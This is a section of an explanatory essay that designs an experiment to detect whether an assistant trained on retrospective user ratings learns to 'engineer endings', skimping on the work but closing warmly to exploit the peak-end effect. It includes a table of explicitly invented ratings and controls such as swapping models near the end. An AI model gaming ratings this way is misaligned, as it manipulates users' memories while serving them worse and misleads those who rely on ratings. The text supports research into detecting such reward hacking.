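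### How to catch an engineered ending

An experiment on engineered endings would train two copies of one model, one on retrospective ratings of whole conversations and the other on the combined score, and compare both with the untrained original. The task has to last long enough for the user to have good and bad stretches, perhaps half an hour. It also has to give the assistant a limited resource, such as computing time, that it can use early or late. Otherwise, a model could improve its endings without making the rest of the conversation worse, and the experiment would show better endings but no harm.

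The researchers would then need momentary ratings from people whose answers weren't used in training. Asking for ratings during a conversation might change how people remember it, so another group should give only a final rating, like the cold-water students who did the experiment without the knob. If the copy trained on retrospective ratings had learned to engineer endings, people would give it higher final ratings than the original and have a better last few minutes with it, but their total experience would be no better or even worse.

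That pattern alone doesn't show that the endings raised the ratings. To test this, the researchers could pick half the conversations at random and switch each one to the other model at a set point near the end, without telling the user. The table gives invented average ratings for two possible results.

| Who handles most of the chat | Who handles the ending | If training improved only endings | If training improved the work |
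|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Original | Trained copy | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Trained copy | Original | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Trained copy | Trained copy | 4.0 | 4.1 |

In the third column, the trained copy's endings add half a star whichever model did the work, and its work is slightly worse than the original's. In the fourth, nearly all the gain comes from the work. The handover should happen after the assistant has solved the problem or failed to. Otherwise, an ending might add half a star because it contains the answer, which would be a legitimate reason for a higher rating.

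The analysis has to look at individuals as well as averages. As Liersch and McKenzie point out, the same added stretch can raise ratings from people who judge by the peak and the end and lower ratings from people who average all the moments. If raters were split evenly between the two, the effects could cancel and the average would show no effect. Each participant should therefore rate several conversations with different endings, which is demanding when each one takes half an hour.

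The model might have learned warm endings for some other reason, such as imitating polite customer service in its training data. To help rule this out, the researchers would train a third copy on retrospective ratings too, but end every training conversation with the same fixed message, so that the copy got no reward for writing good endings. If this copy wrote ordinary endings when later allowed to write its own, while the first copy wrote excellent ones even after neglecting the user for half an hour, the reward for endings would be the only plausible explanation.
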